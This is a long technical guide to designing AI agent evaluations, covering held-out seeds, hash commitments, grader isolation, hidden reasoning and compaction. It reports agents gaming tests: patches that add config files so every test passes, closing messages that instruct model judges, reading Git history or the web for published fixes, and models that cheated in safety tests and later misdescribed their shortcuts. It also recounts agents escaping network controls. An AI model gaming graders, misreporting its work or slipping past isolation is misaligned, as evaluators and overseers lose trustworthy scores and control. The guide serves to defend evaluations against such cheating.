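Suppose the airline agent passes 160 of the 200 development starts and 124 of the 200 held-out starts, with one trial per start. That is 80% against 62%, a gap of 18 points. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap would typically vary by chance, is:

```
sqrt( 0.80 × 0.20 / 200  +  0.62 × 0.38 / 200 ) = 0.0445, or about 4.5 points
```

The gap is about four times its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 27 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it. A 5-point gap would have been inconclusive with sets of this size. Using four times as many starts in each set would halve the standard error.

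The calculation doesn't show whether the tuned agent's 18-point drop comes from overfitting or from a harder held-out set. To check, the evaluator can run an agent that nobody tuned on the development starts. If this agent scores 55% on the development starts and 54% on the held-out starts, the two sets are probably about equally hard, and the tuned agent has lost 17 points more than the untuned one. The standard error of that difference is at most about 7 points if the two agents tend to fail on the same starts, so the evidence of overfitting is still fairly strong. If the untuned agent also loses 18 points, the held-out starts are probably harder.

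The runs on public and held-back tasks also need the same conditions. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports 76.1% for his solver on public tasks and 72.9% on semi-private ones. He attributes part of the gap to weaker performance on unseen tasks. But the semi-private run used OpenAI's no-data-retention mode, which disabled tool calls, and the provider's service was unstable at the time. The 3.2-point gap is small enough that these differences could explain most of it.

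For the airline agent, the evaluator should report 62% as the result. The development score helps diagnose the agent, but developers chose the agent partly because it did well on the development starts.

### How held-out starts leak

The simplest way to leak a seed is to put it in a filename, such as `trial_seed_48213.json` in the agent's workspace. An agent with a command line and a copy of the generator can use the seed to rebuild the starting state and the correct final table. Seeds can also appear in error messages and logs, where the agent may see them during the trial or its developers may see them afterwards. The harness should give each trial a meaningless identifier and keep the mapping from identifiers to seeds outside the environment.

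Secret seeds must also be hard to guess. If the development seeds run from 1 to 200, developers will probably try 201 to 400 next. Random seeds are better, but many generators accept only 32-bit seeds, which allow about 4.3 billion values. Someone who has seen one held-out bookings table could generate starts until one matched. At 10,000 starts a second, trying every seed would take five days on one processor. The matching seed would also reveal the delays the agent had not yet encountered. With keyed draws, the evaluator can use a random 128-bit number as the master seed, which has far too many possible values to search this way.

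Scores also leak information. Suppose developers submit twenty versions of an agent, each with a true success rate of 62% on starts like these. If the results are independent, the best score on the 200 held-out starts will average about 68% by chance. The developers will keep that version although it is no better than the others. If they also learn which starts the agent failed, they can tune the next version to those starts. Evaluators can limit submissions, return only a total score and use a fresh set of starts for the final result. ARC Prize tells providers that its evaluations are not a tool for iterative development.

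### Committing to seeds in advance

If only the evaluator knows the seeds, developers may suspect that it swapped some starts after seeing the results. The evaluator can rule this out by publishing a hash of the seeds before the run and the seeds themselves afterwards. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

Publishing a plain hash of a 32-bit seed lets an attacker recover the seed by hashing all 4,294,967,296 possible seeds and looking for a match. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second would finish in under five seconds. A single hash of a list of 200 independent random seeds would be far harder to reverse, but 200 consecutive seeds are as easy to recover as one seed, because the attacker only has to find the first.

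The remedy is a *salt*, a long random value that the evaluator adds before hashing. Websites that hash passwords can store the salt openly, but here it must stay secret until the evaluator reveals the seeds:

```
before the run, publish:  SHA-256(salt | generator hash | seed 1, ..., seed 200)
after the run, publish:   the salt, the generator's code and the 200 seeds
```

With a random 256-bit salt, an attacker would have to guess the salt as well as the seeds. An evaluator that wants to reveal seeds one at a time needs a separate hash and salt for each. The commitment should also include the generator's hash because changing the code could make the same seeds produce different starts.

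A commitment doesn't show how the evaluator chose the seeds. The evaluator could privately run a favoured agent on 2,000 starts and commit to the 200 on which that agent did best. To prevent this, the evaluator can commit to a secret key and name a future public random event, such as a lottery draw. After the draw, it computes the seeds from the key and the result, so it can't know them when it commits. It could still pass the seeds to a developer after the draw.

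### What secrecy costs

While the starts are secret, outsiders can't look for broken ones or find out where an agent failed. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, the 25 public games have individual results, but the other 110 have only aggregate scores. Outsiders therefore have to trust the foundation, which accepts donations from AI laboratories. It discloses its donors, says they get no access to the hidden sets, and has three outside academics review its testing policy, though not each result.

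Chung and colleagues plan to publish everything, including all the seeds and solutions, so anyone will be able to rerun their tests and report mistakes. But after the release, all 1,800 worlds will become development starts for later models, and a high score will be harder to interpret.

An evaluator with a generator can produce new airline starts with almost no effort, so it can keep 200 of them secret until it publishes the scores, then release them for outside checking and generate another 200 for the next round. The checking comes a few weeks late, but the delay is worth accepting because it keeps developers from tuning their agents to the starts before they are scored.

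Hand-built tasks take much more work to replace. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on people and kept 135, so it has good reason to keep the private ones secret for longer. Evaluators with hand-built tasks could let an outside reviewer play a random sample of the hidden ones under a confidentiality agreement and publish how many were broken.

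## Keeping reward code and answers out of the agent's reach

Even if the test seeds are secret, an agent can pass without doing the task if it can open a file that holds the correct final table or edit the grader. The evaluator therefore has to draw a *trust boundary*, the line between what the agent can influence and what the grader may rely on.

This is easy for the airline task because the grader reads the bookings table and ignores the agent's message that the booking has moved.

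Reward code and answers are harder to protect when the agent has a command line. Suppose the evaluator adds a programming task based on the bug described earlier, in which `move_booking` returns "moved" even though the write to the database fails. The agent gets the tool's source code and must repair it. It can write files, install packages and start programs, and the grader has to run the repaired code to test it. If the grader does that in the agent's container, the agent may be able to change the tests, the program that runs them or the file that holds the score.

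### How a patch could change its own test results

In SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real GitHub bug reports, the boundary between the agent and the reward code can fail without anyone editing a test. The agent submits a patch, a set of changes to a project's code. The harness applies it in a container, runs the project's tests there and reads the results from their output. Before the tests start, the harness restores the test files that the benchmark supplies, so an agent gains nothing by changing those.

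Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that this reset leaves in place any other file the patch adds. The test program automatically loads certain configuration files, and a patch could add one that makes every test count as passed, whatever the code does.

Starting each trial in a fresh container doesn't help here, because the harness carries the file in with the patch. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites a note in the harness's code that a patch can print lines reporting passed tests. The harness catches these lines only if the test command also ends with an error.

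### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of cheating on benchmarks and sorted the causes into eight classes. In an airline evaluation, the flaws could look like this:

| Class of flaw | Airline example |
|---|---|
| Agent and grader not isolated | The grader runs in the container where the agent has a command line |
| Answers shipped with the test | The correct final table is in the agent's workspace |
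| Agent's input runs as code in the grader | The grader executes the agent's answer when it should only read it as text |
| Instructions to a model judge | The agent's closing message tells the judge to pass the trial |
| Weak string matching | Any reply containing "305" passes, so a list of every flight passes too |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader crashes on a malformed table and counts the crash as a pass |
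| Trust in untrusted output | The grader takes the score from a file that the agent can write |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights on the database but needs only two tools |

BenchJack directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The coding agent maps how the benchmark runs and scores trials, searches the code for the eight kinds of flaw, and writes an exploit that earns the highest score it can without doing the tasks. The exploit must use the benchmark's official entry point and a default or minimal agent. It may use only information a model could see and actions a model could take during the evaluation.

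Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks for programming, web browsing, desktop use and other work. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. It scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench, because the tasks vary more and the exploit didn't cover all of them.

BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws, but this count is a poor measure of their impact because most flaws affected either one task or an entire benchmark. One flaw that affects every task matters more than dozens that affect one each. In six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaws included poor isolation, trust in output the agent could write, or both.

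### Why patches often failed

Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack had found. When they reran the original exploits, almost all failed. An evaluator who ran only this test would have concluded that the benchmarks were fixed.

But when BenchJack audited the patched versions, it found new exploits. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the design of the weaker benchmarks, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. A patch can block one way of changing the result, but the agent still controls the environment where the grader runs.

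The four other benchmarks were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Wang and colleagues describe designs like these as having strong isolation, deterministic scoring and structured output. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could hack fewer than 10% of the tasks on each benchmark, and none on WebArena or OSWorld.

Isolation probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the patches worked on SWE-bench Pro, where the audit had listed poor isolation among the main flaws. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The same coding agent, Claude Code, acted as both attacker and defender, so it may have missed the same weaknesses in both roles.

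### From possible cheating to actual cheating

BenchJack reads the grader's code before it writes an exploit, an advantage that Wang and colleagues call "clairvoyant". An agent in an ordinary run would have to discover the weakness during the task and choose to use it. The audit shows that a perfect score on these benchmarks doesn't prove that an agent solved anything, but it doesn't measure how many published scores are false.

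Cheating can be far rarer in ordinary runs. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites Stein, Brown and colleagues, who audited 464 successful runs on Cybench, a set of security challenges, and found that 16 (3.4%) had succeeded through published solutions or overwritten tests.

Agents can pass the same flawed task honestly or by cheating. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) describes a task in which agents had to work out which telecom records belonged together. In one run, the agent built a program that did this from the supplied files. In another, the agent downloaded the hidden labels from the task's public repository and converted them into an answer. Both runs earned full reward, so a reader could distinguish them only by checking a record of what each agent did.

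Asking an agent whether it cheated is no substitute for a record of what it did. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute took banned shortcuts. When the testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

### RewardHackingAgents and CheatBench

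In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) compared what agents did unprompted with what a scripted attacker could do. They used three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. In each, the agent edits code in a workspace to raise a test score. It can cheat by changing the script that computes the score or by letting the training code read the test data.

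Atinafu and Cohen ran the tasks under four sets of rules, with 120 scripted attacks per set of rules for each of two models. The attacks gave the same result every time:

| Score comes from | Training code may read test data | Changing the score | Reading test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script in the workspace | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Clean copy outside the workspace | Yes | Fails | Succeeds |
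| Script in the workspace | No | Succeeds | Fails |
| Clean copy outside the workspace | No | Fails | Fails |

An evaluator who protects only the grader therefore leaves the answers exposed, and hiding the answers does nothing to protect the grader.

In the unscripted runs, agents tried to tamper with the evaluation in half the episodes, although their prompt asked only for a better score. Atinafu and Cohen recorded no attempts to read the test data, but their logging can miss files that a separate program opens. The 50% rate pools two agent set-ups, so it could mean that both tampered half the time or that one always did and the other never did. The two models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, are small and old, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents. The table is more useful because it depends mainly on who can read or write which files.

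The full set of restrictions also raised the median running time by about 2% when the agent made no edits. With real agents, computing the score outside the workspace raised it by roughly 25 to 31%, partly because the agents triggered more evaluations.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests current agents by deliberately giving them opportunities to cheat. The agent gets an assignment that calls for honest work, and the environment contains a clue that leads to an answer. In one environment, the agent has to work out from a photograph's contents where it was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does.

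Across ten categories of work, the overall score ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Nine of the categories count attempts to cheat, successful or not. The tenth measures how far an agent shifts a forecast towards the user's opinion, so the overall score isn't strictly a share of runs. Scores can also vary widely between categories. GPT-6 Sol scored 71.9% overall but 0% on software engineering.

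These rates apply to situations designed to tempt the agent. In several environments, honest work can't succeed. For example, the checker for one jigsaw-counting task accepts a planted number and rejects the true count. An agent that would have stopped after an honest success can't do so there. It is also a mistake to trust an agent because its score is low. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* calls Claude Opus 5.5 the most trustworthy of the nine agents, but Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

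They also added a sentence to the prompts, either telling the agent to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, or simply "Don't cheat!" Rounded to whole percentages, the overall scores changed as follows:

| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 47% | 46% | 37% |
| With the "own work" reminder | 80% | 4% | 16% | 22% |
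| With "Don't cheat!" | 59% | 3% | 13% | 17% |

A reminder is easy to add and makes the rules clear, so evaluators should include one when they want to measure capability. It can't replace the trust boundary, because some agents cheat anyway.

### Answers in the repository's history and on the web

A coding task taken from a real project has a published answer, because someone has already fixed the bug. If the project was copied after the fix, its Git history usually still contains the fix when the evaluator restores the files to their state before it. The agent can find the fix with ordinary Git commands, even in a container that has never been used for a trial.

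*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how the evaluation team at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found this problem. Over one weekend, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard, but its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump. The agent had been searching the project's history for the reference solution. The team found the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench, in the code that builds SWE-PolyBench's containers and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual, where leftover version tags could reveal the fix.

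Agents differ widely in whether they use such an answer. CheatBench includes twenty SWE-Bench Pro tasks with the history and GitHub access left in place. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix, while DeepSeek V4 Pro looked for it on 68% of the tasks. Leaving the history in can therefore change leaderboard rankings as well as raise scores.

Poolside removed the history outside the current branch. Deleting the names of other branches isn't enough, because Git can keep their commits for some time. Copying the files at the starting version into a new repository with a single commit is safer. If the task needs earlier history, for example to find out when a bug appeared, the evaluator can copy only the commits that came before the starting version.

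After the history was removed, agents looked for the project on GitHub. Adams and colleagues tried blocking GitHub, but the benchmark's set-up and grading needed it to install software, and agents had legitimate reasons to read the source code of other libraries. Blocking it still helped on the SWE-bench family. Agents then searched web archives, package registries and other code-hosting sites, where a later release of the same library may contain the fix. Adams and colleagues conclude that no change to the benchmark can prevent agents from finding fixes this way while they have access to the web.

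Access to answers can substantially affect scores even when the task doesn't involve code repositories. Hamin and Edelman mention that models' performance fell by about 15% after Scale AI, another evaluator, blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in internal cybersecurity evaluations got past their network controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face while searching for material related to their tasks. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the evaluation network's isolation failed at a service the agents were allowed to use.

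### The isolation procedure

When the agent has finished repairing `move_booking`, the harness should take these steps in order:

1. Stop every process the agent started.
2. Export only the files the task asked for, and treat them as data. Here that means the source file of `move_booking`, with a limit on its size. The harness copies it without running it.
3. Start a clean grading environment from a pinned image. The agent has never had access to it.
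4. Fetch the hidden tests. They were in neither the agent's container nor the image.
5. Restrict what the submitted code can do. It gets one temporary folder to write in, an ordinary user account, limits on time and memory, and no network.
6. Return a structured result from the grader to the harness, through a channel that the submitted code can't use.

Stopping old processes matters most before the tests arrive, because any process still running can read them. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, copies its scoring rubric into the container only after the agent's turn. It stops leftover processes before grading, again after the automatic checks and again once the grader has finished. The repetition makes sense because the checks can run the agent's code, which may start new processes.

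When *sudo L7* collects the agent's changes for export, it ignores the repository's own Git configuration, because the agent could have edited that configuration to hide some of them. Writing the list of files to export by hand would take a long time for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) derives a first version of the list automatically by running the reference solution and recording which files change. It then checks that a solver can still complete the task. This check is essential because another correct solution may change files that the reference solution did not, and it would fail if the export left them out.

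Some tasks ask for something that runs, such as a web server, so stopping the agent's processes would destroy the result. The evaluator can instead ask for the server's files and a command to start it, then run that command in the grading environment. The instructions have to state this requirement, or an agent that started the server by hand will fail for a reason it couldn't have known.

A result for the repair task might look like this:

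```
{"trial": "k7f2",
 "submission": "SHA-256 of the exported file",
 "status": "completed",
 "tests": {"moves_booking": "pass", "reports_failed_write": "fail"}}
```

The harness should accept only the fields and values it expects, and it must never count a missing result as a pass. Wang and colleagues found this mistake in MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Its grader turned any crash into an empty score, which later code didn't treat as a failure. Dropping crashed trials from the total is also unsafe, since an agent could then improve its average by crashing the grader on tasks it can't solve. If a machine fails during grading, the harness can grade the same exported file again without rerunning the agent.

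Zheng and colleagues estimated how many known exploits each of six common isolation measures would have prevented on its own. A separate grading environment would have prevented the most. None of the measures helped with graders that treat errors as passes or with tests that don't check what the task requires, so the evaluator has to fix those problems in the grader itself.

### When the grader has to run the agent's code

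The procedure protects the grader from everything in the agent's container except the submission. When the submission is a bookings table, this is enough because the grader only reads the rows. But the grader has to run the repaired `move_booking`, which brings the agent's code into the grading environment. If the tests run in the same process as that code, the code can change their results, much as the configuration file could in SWE-bench.

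Rebuilding everything from scratch doesn't solve this. In a theorem-proving task that Zheng and colleagues examined, the agent submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that switched off part of the proof checker. The grader ran in its own environment, but it applied the whole submission, as it was designed to, and gave full marks. Houlamy and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who moved graders for Terminal-Bench tasks into separate containers and repeatedly strengthened them. The strongest attacker that could read the grader's code still succeeded in 63% of attempts.

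The solution is to keep the expected answers and the pass/fail decision outside the sandbox where the submitted code runs. For the repair task, the grader could run a small test database on another machine and put only `move_booking` in the sandbox. In one test, the grader calls the tool to move B18 to flight 410, then looks up B18 directly in the database. In another, the database rejects the write, and the tool has to return an error. If the submitted code prints "all tests passed", the grader treats this as an incorrect return value.

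The code's output is still untrusted, but grading no longer depends on trusting it, because a false answer won't match the expected one and a correct answer to a well-designed hidden test means the code did what the task required. The submitted code also needs a restricted database account that can change bookings but not the database's settings or logs.

Houlamy and colleagues built a framework called SplitBench on this principle. A trusted program, the Oracle, holds the expected answers outside the evaluation environment. It sends inputs to a small adapter inside the environment, which runs the agent's work and sends back the outputs. The Oracle compares the outputs with the answers itself, on the assumption that the agent's code has taken over the whole environment, including the adapter. Each test, or each group of tests that the benchmark runs together, gets a fresh environment, so the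 code can't sabotage a later test. Houlamy and colleagues found that risk in a Terminal-Bench task whose tests ran two versions of a program one after the other. The first version could replace the second before the second was tested.

Other frameworks separate the agent from the scoring process less strictly. Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, runs its scorers outside the sandbox, but a scorer that needs to execute the agent's code usually does so in the sandbox where the agent worked. The Task Standard from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, runs the scoring code in the agent's container under a different user account. This blocks ordinary file access, but the answers can be exposed if the container's permissions are misconfigured or bypassed.

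To test SplitBench, Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, at a median cost of about $10 per task. SplitBench and the original graders agreed on 98.7% of agents' attempts, so moving the grading decision out of the agent's reach rarely changed the score. They then let agents attack the converted tasks with full access to the grading code but not to the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attacks. Most of the successful attacks exploited weak tests inherited from the original tasks, and none used a flaw in SplitBench itself.

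The original graders accepted 230 of another 429 attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. This comparison favors SplitBench, because no conversion was finished until the task rejected these attacks. The 75% figure better indicates how the tasks would fare against a new attacker.

A separate grader must also treat the output it receives as untrusted. In one early conversion, the Oracle used a number from the submitted program to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory. The grader should limit the length of every reply, check its format and never execute it. If the task rewards speed, the grader should measure the time itself, because the submitted program could report a false time.

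Model judges need similar protection, because they may mistake text from the agent for instructions. For example, if a judge reads the airline conversation to decide whether the agent asked before charging the fee, the agent could write in its closing message that the evaluator has already confirmed the customer's consent. *sudo L7* puts tags around the material under review and has its judge ignore instruction files that the agent leaves in the workspace. Tags help a judge distinguish this material from its own instructions, but it may still follow instructions inside the tags. The evaluator should therefore use code for anything code can check, such as the final flight and fee.

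### Visible tests for the agent, hidden tests for the score

Strict isolation can make a task less realistic. Programmers run tests all the time, and an agent that can't may submit code with an error it would easily have caught. An evaluation that withholds the tests would measure how well the agent programs without them, which few users care about.

The evaluator can solve this by providing two sets of tests. The agent gets visible tests in its workspace and may run, change or delete them, because the grader never uses that copy. The hidden tests stay outside until the agent has finished. For the repair task, they could look like this:

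| | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Successful write | B17 moves from flight 201 to 305 | Other bookings move between other flights |
| Failed write | The database is offline | The database refuses the change or drops the connection halfway |
| Who can read them | The agent | The grader |
| Effect on the score | None | They determine it |

An agent that writes special code for booking B17 passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. The hidden tests must check only what the instructions require. If they require a particular error message that the task never mentions, correct repairs will fail, and agents will have an incentive to search for the tests.

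Agents need feedback on more than a few examples for some tasks. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), an agent improves another agent system over many attempts. It can ask a separate grading service to evaluate a version on validation tasks, and the service returns the score and a record of each run. The agent then chooses a final version, which the service evaluates only once on hidden test tasks. This gives the agent realistic feedback while it works but prevents it from using the final test to make further changes. The same arrangement would also work for the airline, with the 200 development starts used for feedback and the held-out starts for the final score.

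Network access is harder to reconcile with isolation. Adams and colleagues argue that searching the web for context is a vital skill, so blocking it would make the test less like the work users want done. They mention an agent that found a related graphics program on its author's website and took inspiration from it without copying the answer. A good programmer might do the same. Many tasks don't need the whole web, though. A saved copy of the documentation and a package server with fixed versions will often be enough. The server must not offer later releases that contain the fix, and the evaluator has to secure it as carefully as the grader.

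When a task needs the live web, the evaluator should state which sources the agent may use, log its requests and check successful runs for copied solutions. The agent can still find a published answer, so a pass is weaker evidence of skill than a pass on an unpublished task.

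## Carrying the model's context and hidden reasoning from one call to the next

A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls. When the airline agent decides whether to charge B17's fee, it has only the context the scaffold sends and any earlier reasoning the provider restores. Two evaluations with the same model, tools and bookings table can therefore test quite different agents, because one agent may still have its plan from three calls ago while the other has to work it out again.

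### What providers return and what the scaffold must send back

Most companies that sell access to reasoning models don't show customers the raw reasoning. The scaffold may get a summary, an encrypted block, an identifier for a copy on the provider's servers, or nothing.

*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, says that providers send customers the model's reasoning in an encrypted block because they don't always keep the conversation after responding. Some customers don't allow the provider to retain data, and others manage the history themselves. In those cases, the customer's software stores the block and returns it with the next request. The provider decrypts it, checks that nobody has altered it and lets the model continue from there.

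OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes two ways to carry hidden reasoning from one call to the next. If OpenAI stores the response, the scaffold can send the response's identifier with the next tool result. If OpenAI doesn't store it, the response includes encrypted reasoning items, and the scaffold must return the full history in its original order. Developers get a readable summary of the reasoning only if they request one.

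Sending the reasoning back doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. By default, GPT-5.6 models use the available reasoning from all earlier turns, while older models use only the current turn's. A turn runs from a user's message to the model's reply and can include many tool calls. The difference hardly affects an agent that repairs a bug in one long turn. In the airline example, however, the customer's consent starts a new turn, so an older model would lose its earlier reasoning about the fee. Each response includes the mode that applied, and the harness should log it.

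According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, Claude's reasoning arrives in a block with two fields. The text field holds a summary written by a different model, or is empty, which is the default on current Claude models. The signature field holds the full reasoning in encrypted form, and no setting returns it in readable form. During a series of tool calls, the scaffold must send back every block unmodified. If Anthropic withholds part of the reasoning for safety, the block has the type `redacted_thinking`, so code that sends back only `thinking` blocks will omit it.

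When Gemini 3 launched in late 2025, Google's documentation described a similar arrangement, with optional summaries and encrypted "thought signatures". Gemini 3 rejected a request if the signature for a tool call in the current turn was missing.

Evaluators who run an open-weight model themselves can read everything it generates, including its reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* lets developers decide how to handle the raw reasoning, but recommends keeping it between tool calls and dropping it after the final reply.

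| Model | What the scaffold gets | What it should send back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's commercial models | An identifier or an encrypted item; a summary on request | The identifier, or every item in order |
| Claude | An encrypted signature, with a summary or empty text | Every block, unchanged |
| Gemini 3, late 2025 | An encrypted signature; a summary on request | The signature, with the tool call it came with |
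| gpt-oss | The raw reasoning | The raw reasoning, until the final reply |

### Truncation and compaction

A long trial eventually fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. With *rolling truncation*, the scaffold discards the oldest messages as new ones arrive. The scaffold that kept only the instructions and the last four entries of the airline conversation worked this way. With *compaction*, a shorter representation replaces the older part of the conversation:

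```
full history:  policy | request | lookup of B17 | fee question | consent | move | "moved"
truncation:    policy | fee question | consent | move | "moved"
compaction:    policy | "Customer holds B17 and wants flight 305; no fees so far"
                      | fee question | consent | move | "moved"
```

Truncation drops messages predictably, so an auditor can work out exactly which ones the model still had. A compacted history can keep an early fact that truncation would discard, but it can also omit or misstate one. An auditor can check for either problem only if the summary is readable.

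When the conversation passes a size chosen by the developer, OpenAI's server condenses it into an encrypted compaction item, which isn't readable but carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". The developer can also request compaction at a particular point, but the resulting item doesn't include tools that the scaffold added during the conversation, so the scaffold has to supply them again. If the airline's scaffold had added `charge_fee` only after the customer consented, and didn't supply it again after compaction, the agent could no longer charge the fee.

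Scaffolds can also write their own summaries, but recent security checks make this harder. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* (2026) describes a check that rejects a request if the instructions, tools or messages before a thinking block have changed. People had been able to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning by editing earlier messages, and could then use that reasoning to train other models. A scaffold that replaces old messages with a summary can also trigger the check. Developers can have the API drop the affected blocks instead of rejecting the request, but the model then continues without that reasoning. Anthropic offers its own compaction as a replacement for the scaffold's summaries.

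For Claude Fable 5.2, the check applies to all accounts. For Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, so two evaluators running the same scaffold with Opus 5.5 could get different results if only one of their accounts was created before that date.

From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes a reasoning item if someone has inserted or edited content before it. Deleting whole messages doesn't by itself cause this, but shortening an old tool result does. An evaluator who moves a scaffold to a newer model should therefore check whether the scaffold's method of shortening the context now causes reasoning items to be removed.

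### Four ways to carry memory forward

A scaffold can drop the reasoning after each call, have the model write visible notes, send the opaque reasoning back with the next call, or use the provider's compaction. It can also combine these methods, for example by sending back recent reasoning and compacting the rest.

| Design | What the model remembers | What an auditor can read | Can another provider's model run under it? |
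|---|---|---|---|
| Drop reasoning | Messages, tool calls and results still in the context | Everything the model carries forward | Yes |
| Carry visible notes | The same, plus whatever it chose to write down | Everything it carries forward, including the notes | Yes, if it can follow the note format |
| Return opaque reasoning | Messages, plus earlier reasoning that the provider accepts | The messages and at most a summary of the reasoning | Only with code for that provider, and the blocks don't transfer |
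| Use provider compaction | Recent messages and a condensed version of the rest | The full transcript, but with OpenAI not the condensed version | Only if its provider offers compaction |

Dropping reasoning is the simplest design, but not every interface allows it. Anthropic requires thinking blocks during tool calls, so a scaffold can discard them only by ending the turn after each action and sending the next observation as an ordinary user message. Every model can then receive the same text, but developers don't normally use Claude with tools this way.

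With notes, the model decides what to remember. After moving B17, the airline agent could write "B17 moved to 305. Customer accepted $40. Next: charge fee." If it writes only "B17 moved", it may later ask the customer for consent again or forget the fee. An evaluation that uses notes therefore also tests how well the model writes them.

Readable notes aren't always easy to understand. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. One of its notes read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. With effort, an auditor can decode this by watching the replay.

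When a scaffold asks the model for notes to carry into the next call, it should ask for facts and next steps, not for the model's reasoning. Anthropic warns that several Claude models may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the reply, so a badly worded request for notes could cause refusals that look like failures at the task.

### The ARC-AGI-3 evidence

The largest published differences come from the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% with the official scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness.

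That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some short notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI rebuilt the harness to retain reasoning through stored response identifiers and to use compaction.

On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same measure. The model solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

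ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* defines the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every provider, in which the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing context. For Astra, it preserved the model's opaque reasoning between requests and compacted longer conversations.

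| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

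The best scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, come from different effort levels. The gap is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort, because the Standard score falls sharply while the Provider Adapter score hardly changes. In the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter was about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

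ARC Prize reports single runs, so the small differences between the Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for gaps of 36 to 81 points that all go the same way. ARC Prize's policy also caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but all twelve runs in the table cost more. Unless ARC Prize made an exception for these runs, the published policy doesn't describe how it tested Astra.

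Neither experiment shows how much each setting contributed, because retained reasoning and compaction changed together. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned less before each action once it had its earlier reasoning, and that compaction then raised the score further, but it doesn't give a separate score for either step. OpenAI also changed the size limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, which it says makes little difference because most of the text is game grids, in which each character is about one token.

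Without the request logs, we can't tell from the "none" row whether retained reasoning explains the 61.5-point gap. If Astra did no reasoning at that setting, there was nothing to retain, and something else must explain the gap. But according to OpenAI's current guide, Astra rejects this setting, and the Standard score for "none" is twice the score for "low". The harness may have left the setting blank, so that the model reasoned at its default level.

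To separate the effects, an evaluator would need two more conditions:

| | Rolling truncation | Compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning dropped | Official harness in July 2026 | Not reported |
| Reasoning retained | Not reported | OpenAI's harness |

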